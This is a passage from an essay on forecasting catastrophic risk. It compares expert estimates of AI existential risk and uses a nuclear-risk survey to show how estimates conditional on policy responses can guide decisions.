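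The sceptics' and concerned group's estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of about 170. Ord's estimates with and without a stronger response differ by a factor of two, and the top of Greenblatt's range is about eleven times the bottom. If these are typical, different assumptions about the response can explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about values or present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures after each breakthrough, as he says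 they always have, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance. So they disagree partly about the response, though for Yampolskiy the question is whether a response can work at all. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and human coders checked the extracted arguments of only thirty speakers.

### Asking for the risk with and without a policy

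A better survey would specify the response that forecasters should assume. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) did this for nuclear weapons in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, another Forecasting Research Institute study. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Participants then estimated the risk if governments adopted particular policies. The median expert thought six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster put the reduction at 42%.

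The survey also asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy. Experts thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of nuclear states would cut the risk by a quarter, to 3.75%, but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. For the overall forecast to be 5%, the risk without the network must be about 5.2%:

0.15 × 3.75% + 0.85 × 5.2% ≈ 5%.

Here the warning and the forecast are nearly the same, because hardly anyone expects the response. Experts thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of adoption to 25%, which would lower the forecast to about 4.85%. For an event that would cause 10 million deaths, that 0.15-percentage-point reduction is an expected saving of about 15,000 lives. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

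The same method can show where the risk is concentrated. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to about 10%. Scenarios with an invasion then account for 2.5 of the 5 percentage points, or half of the total risk.

Most work on AI catastrophe doesn't offer comparisons of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds existing analyses hard to use for choosing between policies or setting limits on risk, because they mostly describe scenarios and leave the uncertainty implicit. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the chance of doom under a given safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall chance, and their method can already be used to calculate this. If each route has a 50% chance of failing, the overall risk is 6%, but it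 would be 12.5% if a ban were impossible, and 5% if campaigners raised the chance of a ban from 50% to 60%.
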